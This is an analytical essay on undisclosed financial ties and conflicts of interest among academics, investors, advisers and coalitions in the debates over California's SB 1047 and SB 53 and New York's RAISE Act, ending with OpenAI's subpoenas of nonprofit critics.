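Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, set out his objections on 29 August in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). He argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he wrote, and its maker cannot control which. He compared holding an AI developer liable to holding the motor's maker responsible for the bomb.

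The analogy leaves out the bill's limits on liability, which Marcus had pointed out to Li. It also works best where a legitimate business uses the model to offer a product to the public. A law about blenders binds the companies that make them, but a terrorist who downloads a model will ignore any law about how to use it. Academics who supported the bill made this point in a letter to Newsom, asking what the "application" would be in such a case. Ng could answer that a motor factory can't stop a bomb-maker either, but an AI developer might learn from safety tests, before releasing a model, that it gives unusual help with weapons.

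Ng acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill, for example by removing the perjury penalty and adding minimum costs. He still expected companies to need "armies of lawyers", and he thought the expense would discourage open models, which researchers use to find safety problems. He also accused some developers of closed models of lobbying for rules that would hurt their open competitors. He didn't name them, and OpenAI, the best-known developer of closed models, opposed this bill.

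TIME printed far more about Ng than Fortune had about Li. The note under his article listed his senior positions at an investment fund, AI Fund, and three other businesses (DeepLearning.AI, LandingAI and Coursera), as well as his adjunct professorship at Stanford. The list may not have been complete, and it didn't show what his holdings were worth or whether he had other directorships.

Other publications listed fewer of Ng's roles. VentureBeat called him the founder of DeepLearning.AI, and Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* called him a tech entrepreneur. In July Goldman had described him only by his past role at Google Brain, although in the same article she named Hendrycks's position at xAI and the foundation that funded his non-profit. Her readers therefore learned more about a supporter's ties than about an opponent's, though Ng had no control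 over that.

The bill's effect on Ng's finances is hard to work out. Companies that build products on free models would have suffered if those models had disappeared. But Ng asked legislators to regulate products instead of models, which would shift the burden towards companies that sell products. If AI Fund mostly backs such companies, his alternative could have cost it more than SB 1047 would have, depending on how strict the rules were. He named two uses that he wanted the law to stop, deepfake pornography and fake reviews, and neither has an obvious connection to his online course business.

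Ng told Goldman that he had spoken to Wiener and given him feedback, but that the amendments up to July had not addressed his concerns. None of the articles that quoted him accused him of a conflict of interest.

### The letter asking for a veto

After the legislature passed the bill, opponents collected signatures for an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto it. The letter's website gives the date of its last update as 16 September 2023, but the year must be a mistake for 2024, because Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The list has 228 numbered entries, but four people appear twice, so there are 224 signatories.

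Most signatories were founders, investors and employees who named their companies. Three people listed a16z or its cryptocurrency arm, and three listed Meta. But the first three names on the list are Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, all professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Nine signatories in all identified themselves as university professors, and none of the nine listed a company.

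LeCun was one of the nine. Entry 208 lists him as the Jacob T. Schwartz Professor of Computer Science at NYU and omits his job at Meta. A reader who counted professors and company employees separately would have counted him only as a professor, though he was both.

The format allowed LeCun to name both New York University and Meta. Four entries list two organisations, including one from a doctoral student who gave his university and the chip company AMD. Entries such as "Mr, N/A" and "Head of AI partnerships, Large corporation" suggest that signatories filled in their own details and that nobody edited them much. If so, LeCun's entry would have appeared as he wrote it, even with both affiliations.

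LeCun may have had a good reason to leave Meta out, since employees often sign as private citizens so that nobody takes their opinion for the company's. That reason is weaker here because Meta had publicly opposed the bill since June, so naming it would not have misled anyone about its position. The omission probably deceived few people. Newsom's staff very likely knew where LeCun worked, since he was among the best-known scientists in the field and newspapers were calling him Meta's chief AI scientist that month.

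The letter shares a passage of 26 consecutive words, including the phrase "a downstream chilling effect", with the open letter against the bill that a16z had published in late June and that Goldman quoted. Two people can reach the same objection independently, as Li and a16z may have done, but they don't independently write the same 26 words. Either the organisers copied a16z's letter or both texts came from a common draft.

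a16z had encouraged people to reuse its words. It ran a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. That doesn't show that a16z organised the September letter, which names no organiser. Signatories may not have noticed the overlap, and a professor can sincerely agree with a sentence that an investor wrote. A reader should still not treat the letter as wholly separate from a16z's campaign.

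Some of the professors also gave their own reasons. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would end the open development of models, which he considered essential for research, including safety research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked Newsom to regulate how models are used and not to scare people away from releasing them. William Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote that the bill would divert resources from the university's core academic programmes. His claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which placed no duties on academic departments unless they trained an extremely expensive model.

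A few signatories accused the bill's supporters of self-interest. One wrote that they "stand to gain monetarily from this bill" and had set up companies to profit from it, but he named nobody. Others called the bill regulatory capture by large companies, although three of the largest developers opposed it. It would be unfair to attribute these individual comments to LeCun or the other professors on the list.

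### The academics who supported the bill

Supporters had their own letter to Newsom, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, with 81 signatories, about half of them students and postdoctoral researchers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley is listed first, and Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Hany Farid, Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus also signed. According to a footnote, titles and affiliations are for identification only and everyone signed in a personal capacity. A similar note could have let LeCun name Meta without appearing to speak for it.

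This letter disclosed no more about money than the veto letter did. No signatory listed a company, shares or a grant, though the letter had room for such details. Six people who worked outside California added a past connection to the state, such as a doctorate from Berkeley.

A relevant tie for these academics could be a stake in a company, like Hinton's in World Labs, or a grant from a foundation concerned about AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy. Some signatories also had a professional interest, because the letter predicted that liability would encourage more research on testing AI systems, and researchers who do that work could expect more money and attention. Readers could partly see this interest from affiliations such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and its AI Security Initiative.

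The table compares six professors from each letter. "Unverified" means that the question is open, so it should not count for or against anyone.

| Letter | Signatory | Printed beside the name | Other tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | LeCun | NYU professor | Chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Veto | Stoica, Zaharia, Gonzalez | Berkeley professors | Unverified |
| Veto | Ganguli | Stanford professor | Unverified |
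| Veto | Julian Togelius | NYU professor | Unverified |
| Support | Hinton | Emeritus professor, Toronto; Turing Award winner | Investor in World Labs, date unknown |
| Support | Marcus | Emeritus professor, NYU | Founder of an AI company that Uber had already bought |
| Support | Russell, Farid | Berkeley professors | Unverified |
| Support | Bengio | Montreal professor; scientific director of the research institute Mila | Unverified |
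| Support | Tegmark | MIT professor | Unverified |

LeCun's tie is the only one in the table that certainly existed when he signed and that the bill could have affected. Hinton's would be comparable only if he had already invested. Marcus's company matters less because Uber had already paid for it, and SB 1047 could not change the price. Marcus had mentioned the company in his open letter to Li, so both he and LeCun disclosed more in their own texts than in a list of signatures.

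A university title is poor evidence that a professor has no company ties. At four universities, the Abdallas found past or present company ties for 84% of the computer scientists whose histories they could establish. Eight of the twelve professors in the table, four from each letter, come from those universities. Many such ties, like an old internship, would have given a professor no stake in SB 1047.

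Six people from each side are too few to compare the two groups. Even if all the open questions were settled and exactly one of the six professors had a relevant undisclosed tie, that would be little evidence of whether such ties are rare or common. In a random sample, that result would occur about 35% of the time if 10% of all professors had such a tie, and about 30% of the time if 30% did.

These professors are not a random sample either. Most are well known, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that prominent researchers in a neighbouring field were more likely to have industry ties. A proper comparison would cover all nine professors on the veto letter and every professor on the supporters' letter. It would also count grants from safety foundations as carefully as company shares. Otherwise, opponents would appear to have more conflicts only because researchers had looked harder for them.

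## September 2024 to September 2025: Fei-Fei Li as the governor's adviser

On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom named Fei-Fei Li as one of three experts who would help California decide what to do instead. World Labs had launched publicly 16 days earlier, so her tie to the company, which her Fortune article had left out, was already in the news. Li had been one of many people arguing about the bill in August, and she would now help write the advice that legislators would have when they drafted the next one.

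### The appointment and the objection to it

Governor Gavin Newsom's office named Li in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), alongside Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They were to study where the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models were heading. The law firm Orrick noted in *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) that their findings were meant to advise the legislature.

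The announcement identified Li as co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. It did not mention World Labs or her opposition to the bill that Newsom was vetoing in the same release. Newsom had other reasons to pick her, because Stanford and Berkeley had worked with the state on AI since his 2023 executive order.

Supporters of SB 1047 objected within days, pointing out that Li had an AI startup, according to the Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024). Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which had co-sponsored the bill, called it "ironic" to choose people "who have been very outspoken against it" to work on safety guardrails, and she doubted that anything meaningful would result. Her objection would apply equally to a professor with no company. Li had stated her opposition openly, and a governor may reasonably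 pick advisers who agree with him.

Li replied in a statement to Politico that answers the conflict-of-interest charge more directly than anything in the articles by Hashim and Lovely. She said it would be ironic to design safeguards without "the experts who are building in AI", including leaders of startups. She argued that if their seat at the table was a conflict of interest, so was that of Big Tech's leaders, who had the biggest seat.

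This is a good argument against excluding everyone with a company, because many of the people who know how to train large models work for one or own one. It is a weaker argument against disclosure. A Meta executive's letter to a legislator has the company's name on it, while Newsom's announcement named only Li's university post. Newsom had also made Li a leader of the state's study, a role no Big Tech executive held.

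### Why the tie matters more in an advisory post

Readers of Li's article could look up Gary Marcus's reply and decide who was right about the bill. But legislators in 2025 would have only one report commissioned by the governor, who would have to sign any bill they passed. Ignoring his advisers risked another veto, so the report would influence even legislators who found its arguments unconvincing.

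Advisers also choose which questions to discuss. Opponents of SB 1047 had to respond to the duties in Senator Wiener's bill, and anyone could check their criticism against the text. Someone who drafts principles for a future law can leave a subject out, which readers are less likely to notice than a false statement.

The most delicate subject for Li was the threshold that decides which companies a law covers. Depending on where it was set, a law might cover World Labs within a few years or never. Li could have dealt with this by recusing herself from the recommendations on thresholds and leaving them to Chayes and Cuéllar.

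However, unlike the members of SB 1047's proposed Board of Frontier Models, who would have had to divest, the three advisers could only publish recommendations, which the legislature was free to reject. As with Li's article, a sentence about World Labs beside her name would have been enough disclosure.

### Which disclosure rules applied

California's Political Reform Act requires many public officials to file Form 700, a public statement of their investments, business positions and sources of income. It also bars officials from taking part in decisions that would affect those interests. If Li had filed the form, she would normally have listed World Labs and reported the value of her stake within one of several broad ranges, the highest being over $1 million.

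The act probably did not cover the working group. Regulations under it generally exempt bodies that only give advice, but they cover a body whose recommendations officials have regularly approved over a long period without significant changes, because such a body makes the decisions in practice. A new group writing a single report had no such record. The act can also cover an individual consultant who has a contract with a state agency and does the work of a staff official. Neither the veto-day announcement nor the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024) mentions such a contract or any statement of financial interests.

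Stanford requires professors to report their outside financial interests and professional activities every year to university officials, who decide whether a conflict needs managing. Li could therefore have told Stanford everything about World Labs without legislators in Sacramento learning any of it. The working group added that its report was the leads' own scholarly work and did not represent their institutions' positions, although readers knew the leads by their institutions.

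One Stanford page does hint at her other work. Stanford HAI's *Joint California Summit on Generative AI*, an undated list of speakers that also includes Newsom, describes Li as on leave from the computer science department. In March 2025 the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) introduced her as a professor of computer science and founding co-director of the Stanford institute, and it used the same description in a June release (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). She may have returned from leave by then.

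### What the report disclosed about its authors

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), lists 23 authors, including the three leads, and 24 reviewers of the draft. Nobody on either list has a company affiliation listed, and according to a note, affiliations are given for identification only. Neither the opening pages nor the table of contents includes a statement of financial interests.

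The report omitted Ion Stoica's company as well as Li's. Stoica, the first signatory of the September 2024 letter asking for a veto, reviewed the draft and appears in the report only as a Berkeley professor. The veto letter had also listed only his university. SiliconANGLE (2025) identified him as a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks and noted that he had argued against SB 1047. He therefore had a company tie when he signed the letter, although SiliconANGLE didn't give the size of his stake or say how the bill would have affected Databricks.

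The lists include both supporters and opponents of SB 1047. Joseph Gonzalez, who had also signed the veto letter, was one of five senior advisers to the report. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had written to Newsom in support of the bill, reviewed the draft. Most legislative staff who had followed SB 1047 would have known these positions, and many would have known about World Labs. So the missing disclosure in June 2025 probably misled fewer people than the one in August 2024.

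The report's own recommendations are a good reason for it to have included a disclosure of financial interests. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies that publish safety tests by outsiders to say whether they had paid the testers. They also valued assessments that benefit from "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers". Readers of a policy report have the same reason as readers of a safety test to want to know who has money at stake. Fei-Fei Li, one of the report's three leads, ran a company that trained AI models.

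### Testing the charge against the report

Outsiders can seldom test whether a tie changed someone's view, but here they can at least examine the group's later report. If a16z and Li's other investors had decided her conclusions, and she had decided the group's, the report would probably have advised California to leave AI developers alone, or to wait until their models had done serious harm.

The group recommended neither. It wrote that policymakers can act on predictions as well as on harm that has already happened, just as nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be dangerous. It drew lessons from tobacco and oil companies that publicly stressed doubt even though their own research had shown their products to be harmful. The group added that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. Even so, a report written to please AI investors would be unlikely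 to make these comparisons.

The group recommended that companies publish more about how they reduce risks and how their models affect society, areas in which major developers had averaged 31% and 15% respectively on an index of openness. It also wanted them to publish more about their training data, security and testing before release. It supported legal protection for outside researchers, because companies' terms of service often forbid them to look for safety flaws. It suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report conduct that is dangerous but legal, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy.

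The table compares the main recommendations with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| Subject | What the working group recommended | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish risks and the measures taken against them | Adopted |
| Incidents | A government system for collecting reports of harm | Adopted, for serious incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Clear protection, possibly for reports of legal but dangerous conduct | Adopted for employees who work on serious safety risks |
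| Third-party assessment | Independent assessment and legal protection for outside researchers | Mostly left out; large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Training data and effects on society | Publish more about both | Left out |
| Thresholds | Fit them to the law's purpose and update them | Computing power and revenue, with yearly state reviews |

The changes between the draft and the final report are also evidence against the charge. In a sentence about the consequences of doing nothing, the draft referred to "those who speculate about the most extreme risks", as SiliconANGLE quoted it. The final version changed this to "those whose analysis points to the most extreme risks", which is more respectful to people who fear a catastrophe. The final report also added that evidence of some dangers had grown since March, including the danger that models might help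 novices build biological or chemical weapons. Pressure from investors would presumably have had the opposite effect on the text.

Other passages in the report would have suited a16z and World Labs. The report warned against burdensome requirements that favour established companies over startups. It advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what older technologies such as search engines already pose, which can be an argument for fewer rules. It also suggested that companies that disclose their safety practices and let outsiders verify them might face less liability. Researchers without companies commonly hold these views too.

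The report's omissions weaken the test more. In Fortune, Li had attacked SB 1047's liability rules and its shutdown duty. The report's eight principles include neither new liability nor a shutdown duty. The group mostly recommended disclosure, which Li had not criticised. The report is therefore strong evidence that she would not oppose all regulation of AI. But it is little help in judging whether her investors influenced her view of the duties they disliked most, because someone with the same opinions and no investors could have left out the same subjects.

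Another limit is that Li was one of three leads, and the others could have resisted a report that simply opposed regulation. The list of 23 authors makes the group look more independent of her than it was, since 14 of them were at Stanford, where she co-directed an institute. That doesn't show that any of them deferred to her.

How much the report should reduce suspicion of Li depends on how much control she had over it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Li's investors would determine her advice. If they did not, the chance of a report like this one might be 60%. If they did, the chance might be 20%, assuming Li alone controlled the report. Reading it should then lower the reader's suspicion from 50% to 25%. But if her colleagues would probably have insisted on such a report whatever she wanted, that 20% might be 50%, and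 the suspicion should fall only to about 45%.

Publicity similarly limits the test. Critics had raised concerns about Li's startup before the group began work, and the leads had promised to circulate a draft for comment, so anyone tempted to help investors would have known that people were looking for signs of it. The outcome may therefore show that open criticism and a public draft are useful safeguards, even if they can't reveal what an adviser would have written in private.

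### How the report became part of SB 53

Wiener had more reason than most to distrust the group, because Newsom announced it on the day he vetoed Wiener's bill. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to working with the group.

CalMatters reported that the draft was "earning praise" for its recommendations. In June, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, saw the final version as a positive step, according to the group's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

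Wiener's SB 53 had started in early 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July, about three weeks after the final report, he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and his office presented the changes as based on the working group's recommendations. This was good tactics, because Newsom had rejected SB 1047 and asked experts for something better, so he would have found it awkward to reject a bill based on their advice.

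The legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, and Newsom signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The advocacy arm of Olle's organisation was among the new bill's sponsors. She had feared that nothing meaningful would come of the advisory group, but at least her own allies thought something had. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, though, and someone who wanted liability for developers could still think that California would have got a stronger law if Newsom had chosen different advisers. Newsom's own objections to SB 1047 explain the weaker law equally well, since he vetoed that bill before the group existed.

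Li, Chayes and Cuéllar welcomed the new law, SB 53. In a joint statement released by the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), they wrote that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. The statement again identified Li only as co-director of the Stanford institute. Her support is some evidence that she was not simply representing investors opposed to state regulation, but the law put little burden on her company, because its main duties apply only to developers with far more revenue than a startup like World Labs could expect soon.

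## New York, 2025: universities inside an industry coalition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The RAISE Act's opponents included the AI Alliance, a coalition led by IBM and Meta that also has universities as members. The charges in California had been about what individual professors owned and whom they worked for, but in New York a journalist asked about the universities, whose membership might make an industry campaign look like academic opinion.

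### Who belongs to the AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI models and software. *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) presented it as a challenge to the companies that dominated AI. *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (Lucariello, 2023) listed nine American universities or parts of universities among the first participants, including Cornell, NYU, Dartmouth, Notre Dame, Yale and Berkeley's computing college. Northeastern, the University at Buffalo and the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school joined two months later. By June 2025 the Alliance had more than 180 member organisations.

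Dartmouth joined the AI Alliance mainly for research. *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth's entry into AI Alliance* (2024), from the student newspaper The Dartmouth, quoted engineering professor George Cybenko, who said universities could not compete with companies because AI research needs such large resources. The provost, David Kotz, wanted the college to be "at the table" with the industry. He also asked what rights and responsibilities each member had, a question that became more important once the Alliance began to oppose bills.

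Penn's engineering school had less reason to be surprised by the lobbying. Wojcik (2024) announced in *Penn Engineering Joins AI Alliance* that the school would "actively participate" in the Alliance's policy advocacy group. The AI Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* page lists a statement against SB 1047 among the group's published work, though that doesn't show that anyone from Penn helped write it. Other universities could stay out of policy work, since the Alliance asks members to take part in at least one of six areas, only one of which is policy.

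On 20 June 2025 the Alliance announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits (AI Alliance, 2025). One is a charity for research and education, now called the AI Alliance Community. The other is a trade association for advocacy, which signed the letter to New York as the AI Alliance Association.

The charity charges no fee, but members are supposed to contribute staff time or other resources. Companies pay to join the Association. A fee list from the AI Alliance runs from $1,250 a year for a small company to $75,000 for an "anchor member", which can join only by invitation.

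Companies in the three higher tiers may also write between one and four "perspective pieces" a year, and may delegate them "to anyone, e.g. academic". A professor who wrote one would have a tie that readers should know about, even without owning shares or receiving a fee. There is no evidence that any company used this benefit in the fight over the RAISE Act.

### The letter of 10 June 2025

The Association wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature on 10 June. In the letter, the AI Alliance (2025) called the bill's obligations "unworkable" and predicted that the bill would amount to a ban on releasing large open models in the state. It mainly argued, as Meta had against SB 1047, that developers afraid of liability for other people's misuse would stop releasing free models.

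The Association also objected that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to build powerful models with less of it. Lawmakers could respond by choosing a better threshold, and perhaps by covering more models, so the objection is a weak reason to have no law. The bill that passed that month partly dealt with the problem by covering some cheaper models trained on a larger model's output.

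The Association claimed to speak for everyone who works on open AI models and mentioned "academic experts" alongside companies and non-profits. It put only its own name at the bottom, and did not name its members or mention that IBM and Meta led the Alliance.

Three months earlier, in March, the Alliance sent comments to the federal government and explained in a footnote that they were "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization" (AI Alliance, 2025). The New York letter has no such footnote. In September 2024, the Alliance had urged a veto of SB 1047 in its members' name, in a statement that used the words "We, members of the AI Alliance".

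A legislator who read the June letter closely would probably have taken it for industry lobbying. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed the Association among "industry advocates" in its report on the bill. But the phrase "academic experts" suggested otherwise, and an aide who looked up the Alliance would have found Cornell and NYU, two of the state's best-known universities. The Alliance did not announce the split until ten days after the letter, so the aide would have had trouble learning that a separate trade association had sent it.

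### Whether the universities had a vote

No published record shows who approved the letter or whether the Alliance consulted its universities first. The Alliance's published descriptions of its structure suggest that the universities had no vote. The four board members it announced for the Association came from IBM, Meta, the AI company Aitomatic and the software company ServiceNow. The only university seat, ETH Zurich's, was on the charity's board, and the Alliance's website still listed its holder as "To be announced" in April 2026.

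Universities had seats on the AI Alliance's steering committee of 20 member organisations, which advises on projects and strategy. According to the Alliance's summary of its governance, however, the trade association is responsible for lobbying. The summary describes no procedure for members to vote on a letter about a bill.

By July 2026, the AI Alliance's membership page offered the Association's highest-paying members a seat on a policy committee and the next tier a vote for that committee. None of the tiers was for universities. The same page advertised "200+ member organizations", the figure the Alliance uses for the whole coalition. The Association therefore seems to count universities that have no say in its policy when it shows how much support it has.

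One academic, Yann LeCun, did gain a formal role in the AI Alliance. By August 2026 its *Leadership* page listed him as chief science adviser and a member of the charity's board. The page gave both his NYU professorship and his company, AMI Labs. The 2024 letter asking for a veto had disclosed less about him.

### The advertisements

The Alliance began running advertisements against the RAISE Act on 23 November 2025, when the bill needed only Governor Hochul's signature. Citing Meta's Ad Library, Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (The Verge) that the advertisements had probably cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and might have reached more than two million people. The advertisements, titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", claimed that the law would slow an industry that supported 400,000 jobs.

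Field asked nine member institutions whether they knew they had "been inadvertently part of an ad campaign". She also listed some of their ties to AI companies.

| Member | Reply | Tie named in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern | Responded, but sent no comment before publication | Anthropic gave 50,000 students and staff access to its Claude models |
| NYU | None | OpenAI funded a journalism ethics initiative in 2023 |
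| Dartmouth | None | Partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025 |
| Carnegie Mellon | None | Anthropic funded programmes; a professor sits on OpenAI's board |
| Cornell, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, Penn Engineering, Yale Engineering | None | None |

These ties do little to explain the campaign. Field did not list Anthropic or OpenAI among the Alliance's members, and both sell closed models, while the Alliance promotes open ones. Anthropic had also given SB 1047 measured support. A university that takes a position on an AI bill should disclose such a partnership, but an agreement with Anthropic is no sign that the university would oppose the bill.

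Field wrote that "a group of tech companies and academic institutions" had spent the money, and the headline called universities "part of the push". Her evidence shows that the universities belonged to the coalition, but not that they paid for the advertisements, approved them or knew about them. She did not report which of the Alliance's two organisations had paid. Her article appeared two days before Christmas, and the universities' silence doesn't show whether they agreed with the campaign.

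The article contains no comment from the Alliance, which is not known to have replied publicly since. None of the nine institutions is known to have made a statement or withdrawn.

### What Hochul signed

According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), Hochul signed a version of the legislature's bill on 19 December, after lawmakers had reportedly agreed to pass her changes in the new year. Field slightly simplified this process by describing the December law as a rewrite of the bill that had passed in June. MultiState (2025) estimated that Hochul had made such deals on about one bill in seven, and noted that no formal rule forces the legislature to pass the agreed changes. In this case it did pass them, and she signed the amended version in March 2026.

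The most important change for open models was the removal of the June bill's ban on releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction. Developers cannot withdraw an open model once they release it, so they would have had to judge that risk correctly the first time. The amended law also has lower fines.

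Supporters of the bill disagreed about how much they had lost. More than 150 parents had asked Hochul to sign it without changes, and Field's headline called the result "defanged". But the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that backed the bill, celebrated "a key victory" over the industry's money.

The Alliance's $25,000 of advertising probably had little effect on the amendments. Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their lobbying in the state on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), and political committees were advertising against the bill's sponsor. Hochul also had a model in California's SB 53, which, like the amended bill, contains no ban on release.

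### Membership as an institutional conflict

The four disclosure questions are harder to apply to a university that has expressed no opinion. The universities did have a tie, since they belonged to a coalition led by companies with a stake in the bill. The bill could have affected the value of that tie, but only indirectly. If Meta had stopped releasing open models, researchers would have lost free tools. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* had already cited its member universities' use of open models for research. But universities outside the Alliance had the same interest, because they use the same models.

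Membership itself gives a university an interest in staying on good terms with IBM and Meta. A university that hopes for their computing power, data or internships has a reason not to criticise their campaign in public. This is an institutional conflict of interest, and it would exist even if every university had joined purely for research. Studies of corporate funding can count such ties, but they can't show whether one has kept a university quiet.

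The bill itself posed little threat to the universities because it exempted Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for research. BestColleges' *6 New York Colleges to Lead New AI Consortium* lists Cornell, NYU and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute among the project's members, and all three had also joined the Alliance.

A university's membership in the Alliance is almost no evidence of what its professors think. Berkeley's computing college and NYU were already members when the Alliance published its statement against SB 1047 in 2024. Stuart Russell and Hany Farid of Berkeley and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at NYU, still signed the academics' letter supporting the bill. Counting every Cornell professor as an opponent of the RAISE Act would be unfair, just as it was unfair to list academics as funded by Google because of a co-author's fellowship.

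Such ties may matter more in future, because New York now relies on academics to check AI companies' work. In November 2026 Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University to produce evidence for public officials, with more than 80 New York scientists and computing power from Empire AI, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A university's membership of a coalition that Meta helped to found does not give its scientists a stake in Meta, but the programme could easily publish such memberships alongside its test results.

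### What a university could have done

The easiest option was to ask the Alliance to repeat its March footnote in the June letter. If the Alliance had refused, a university could have said on its own website, without taking a position on the bill, that its membership in the Alliance was for research and that it had taken no part in the letter or the advertisements.

A formal dissent would have been harder, because a university would first have needed a position on the RAISE Act, and its professors would probably have disagreed about what it should be. The university could instead have told them that they were free to contradict the Alliance, as some had done over SB 1047.

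Leaving the Alliance would have sent the clearest message, but the university would have lost the research contacts it had joined for. That seems too much to ask over one letter, especially if the university had no say in it. The case for leaving gets stronger if the Alliance keeps mentioning academics in its lobbying after a university has objected. The universities had some warning, because the Alliance had publicly opposed AI safety bills since 2024.

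### The footnote beside Neil Chilson's name

Another letter against the RAISE Act, from May 2025, labels affiliations more carefully. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* lists eight trade associations and policy groups and one individual, Neil Chilson, "Head of AI Policy, Abundance Institute". A footnote to his entry states that the affiliation is for identification only and "does not imply endorsement by the organization itself".

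Readers of that letter therefore knew that Chilson was speaking for himself and the other signatories as organisations, whereas readers of the Alliance's letter could not tell whether Cornell or NYU supported it. However, the footnote is less informative than it looks, because Chilson ran the institute's work on AI policy and his opinion of an AI bill was unlikely to be far from his employer's. The footnote may also have been routine, since *Public Interest Comment* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024), written to a federal agency about open models, includes a similar caveat.

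The footnote also omits who funds the Abundance Institute, and the letter doesn't disclose the other signatories' funders either. Some signatories' industry ties are easy to identify. Chamber of Progress (2024) called itself "a tech industry association" when it opposed SB 1047, and SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, told a federal agency that it had about 375 member companies, including AI developers. Neither description appears in the New York letter, although SIIA's full name strongly suggests that it represents industry. The names Engine, TechFreedom and R Street Institute are much less informative. Legislators would have learned more from a line about each group's main funders than from the asterisk, and they could reasonably request the same information from groups that supported the bill.

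## October 2025 to December 2026: both sides accuse each other of hidden funding

Within about two weeks of SB 53 becoming law in September 2025, a White House adviser and an OpenAI executive publicly questioned the motives of people who supported such laws. Most earlier charges had concerned what an individual professor or founder owned, but the new ones were mainly about who funds nonprofits, coalitions and political committees, which often don't have to name their donors.

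### Sacks and OpenAI question the safety groups

On 14 October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", as Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears about AI. He claimed that Anthropic was spreading fear to get laws that would benefit it and overwhelm smaller startups with paperwork.

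This charge doesn't fit SB 53 well. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse the bill, but it bears costs that a startup mostly avoids because of the revenue test. Sacks's argument would be stronger if many states passed different laws and a small company had to follow all of them. Zeff added that a company with a sophisticated plan to capture regulators would be unlikely to make an enemy of the federal government. That is a fair point about Washington, but a company that is unpopular there could still be influential in Sacramento.

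Four days earlier Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had defended the company's decision to subpoena nonprofits that criticised it. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit business. Several groups had opposed the same plan, and Kwon wrote that this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

### What the subpoenas asked

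At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, described several of the requests:

- OpenAI asked The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, Tyler Johnston, to name every funder, with dates and amounts. It also wanted any documents about OpenAI's governance and structure.
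- It asked Encode, a three-person group that worked on SB 53, for all its documents and communications about that bill or its "potential impact on OpenAI".
- It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents about SB 1047 and about AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring.
- It asked the San Francisco Foundation about its relationship with Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta.

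Johnston told Field that his group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, as its tax filing showed. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the documents OpenAI wanted about Musk and Zuckerberg did not exist, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter post that took Encode's side. Field quoted the Future of Life Institute on the breadth of the subpoenas it received, but not on whether Musk had ever funded it.

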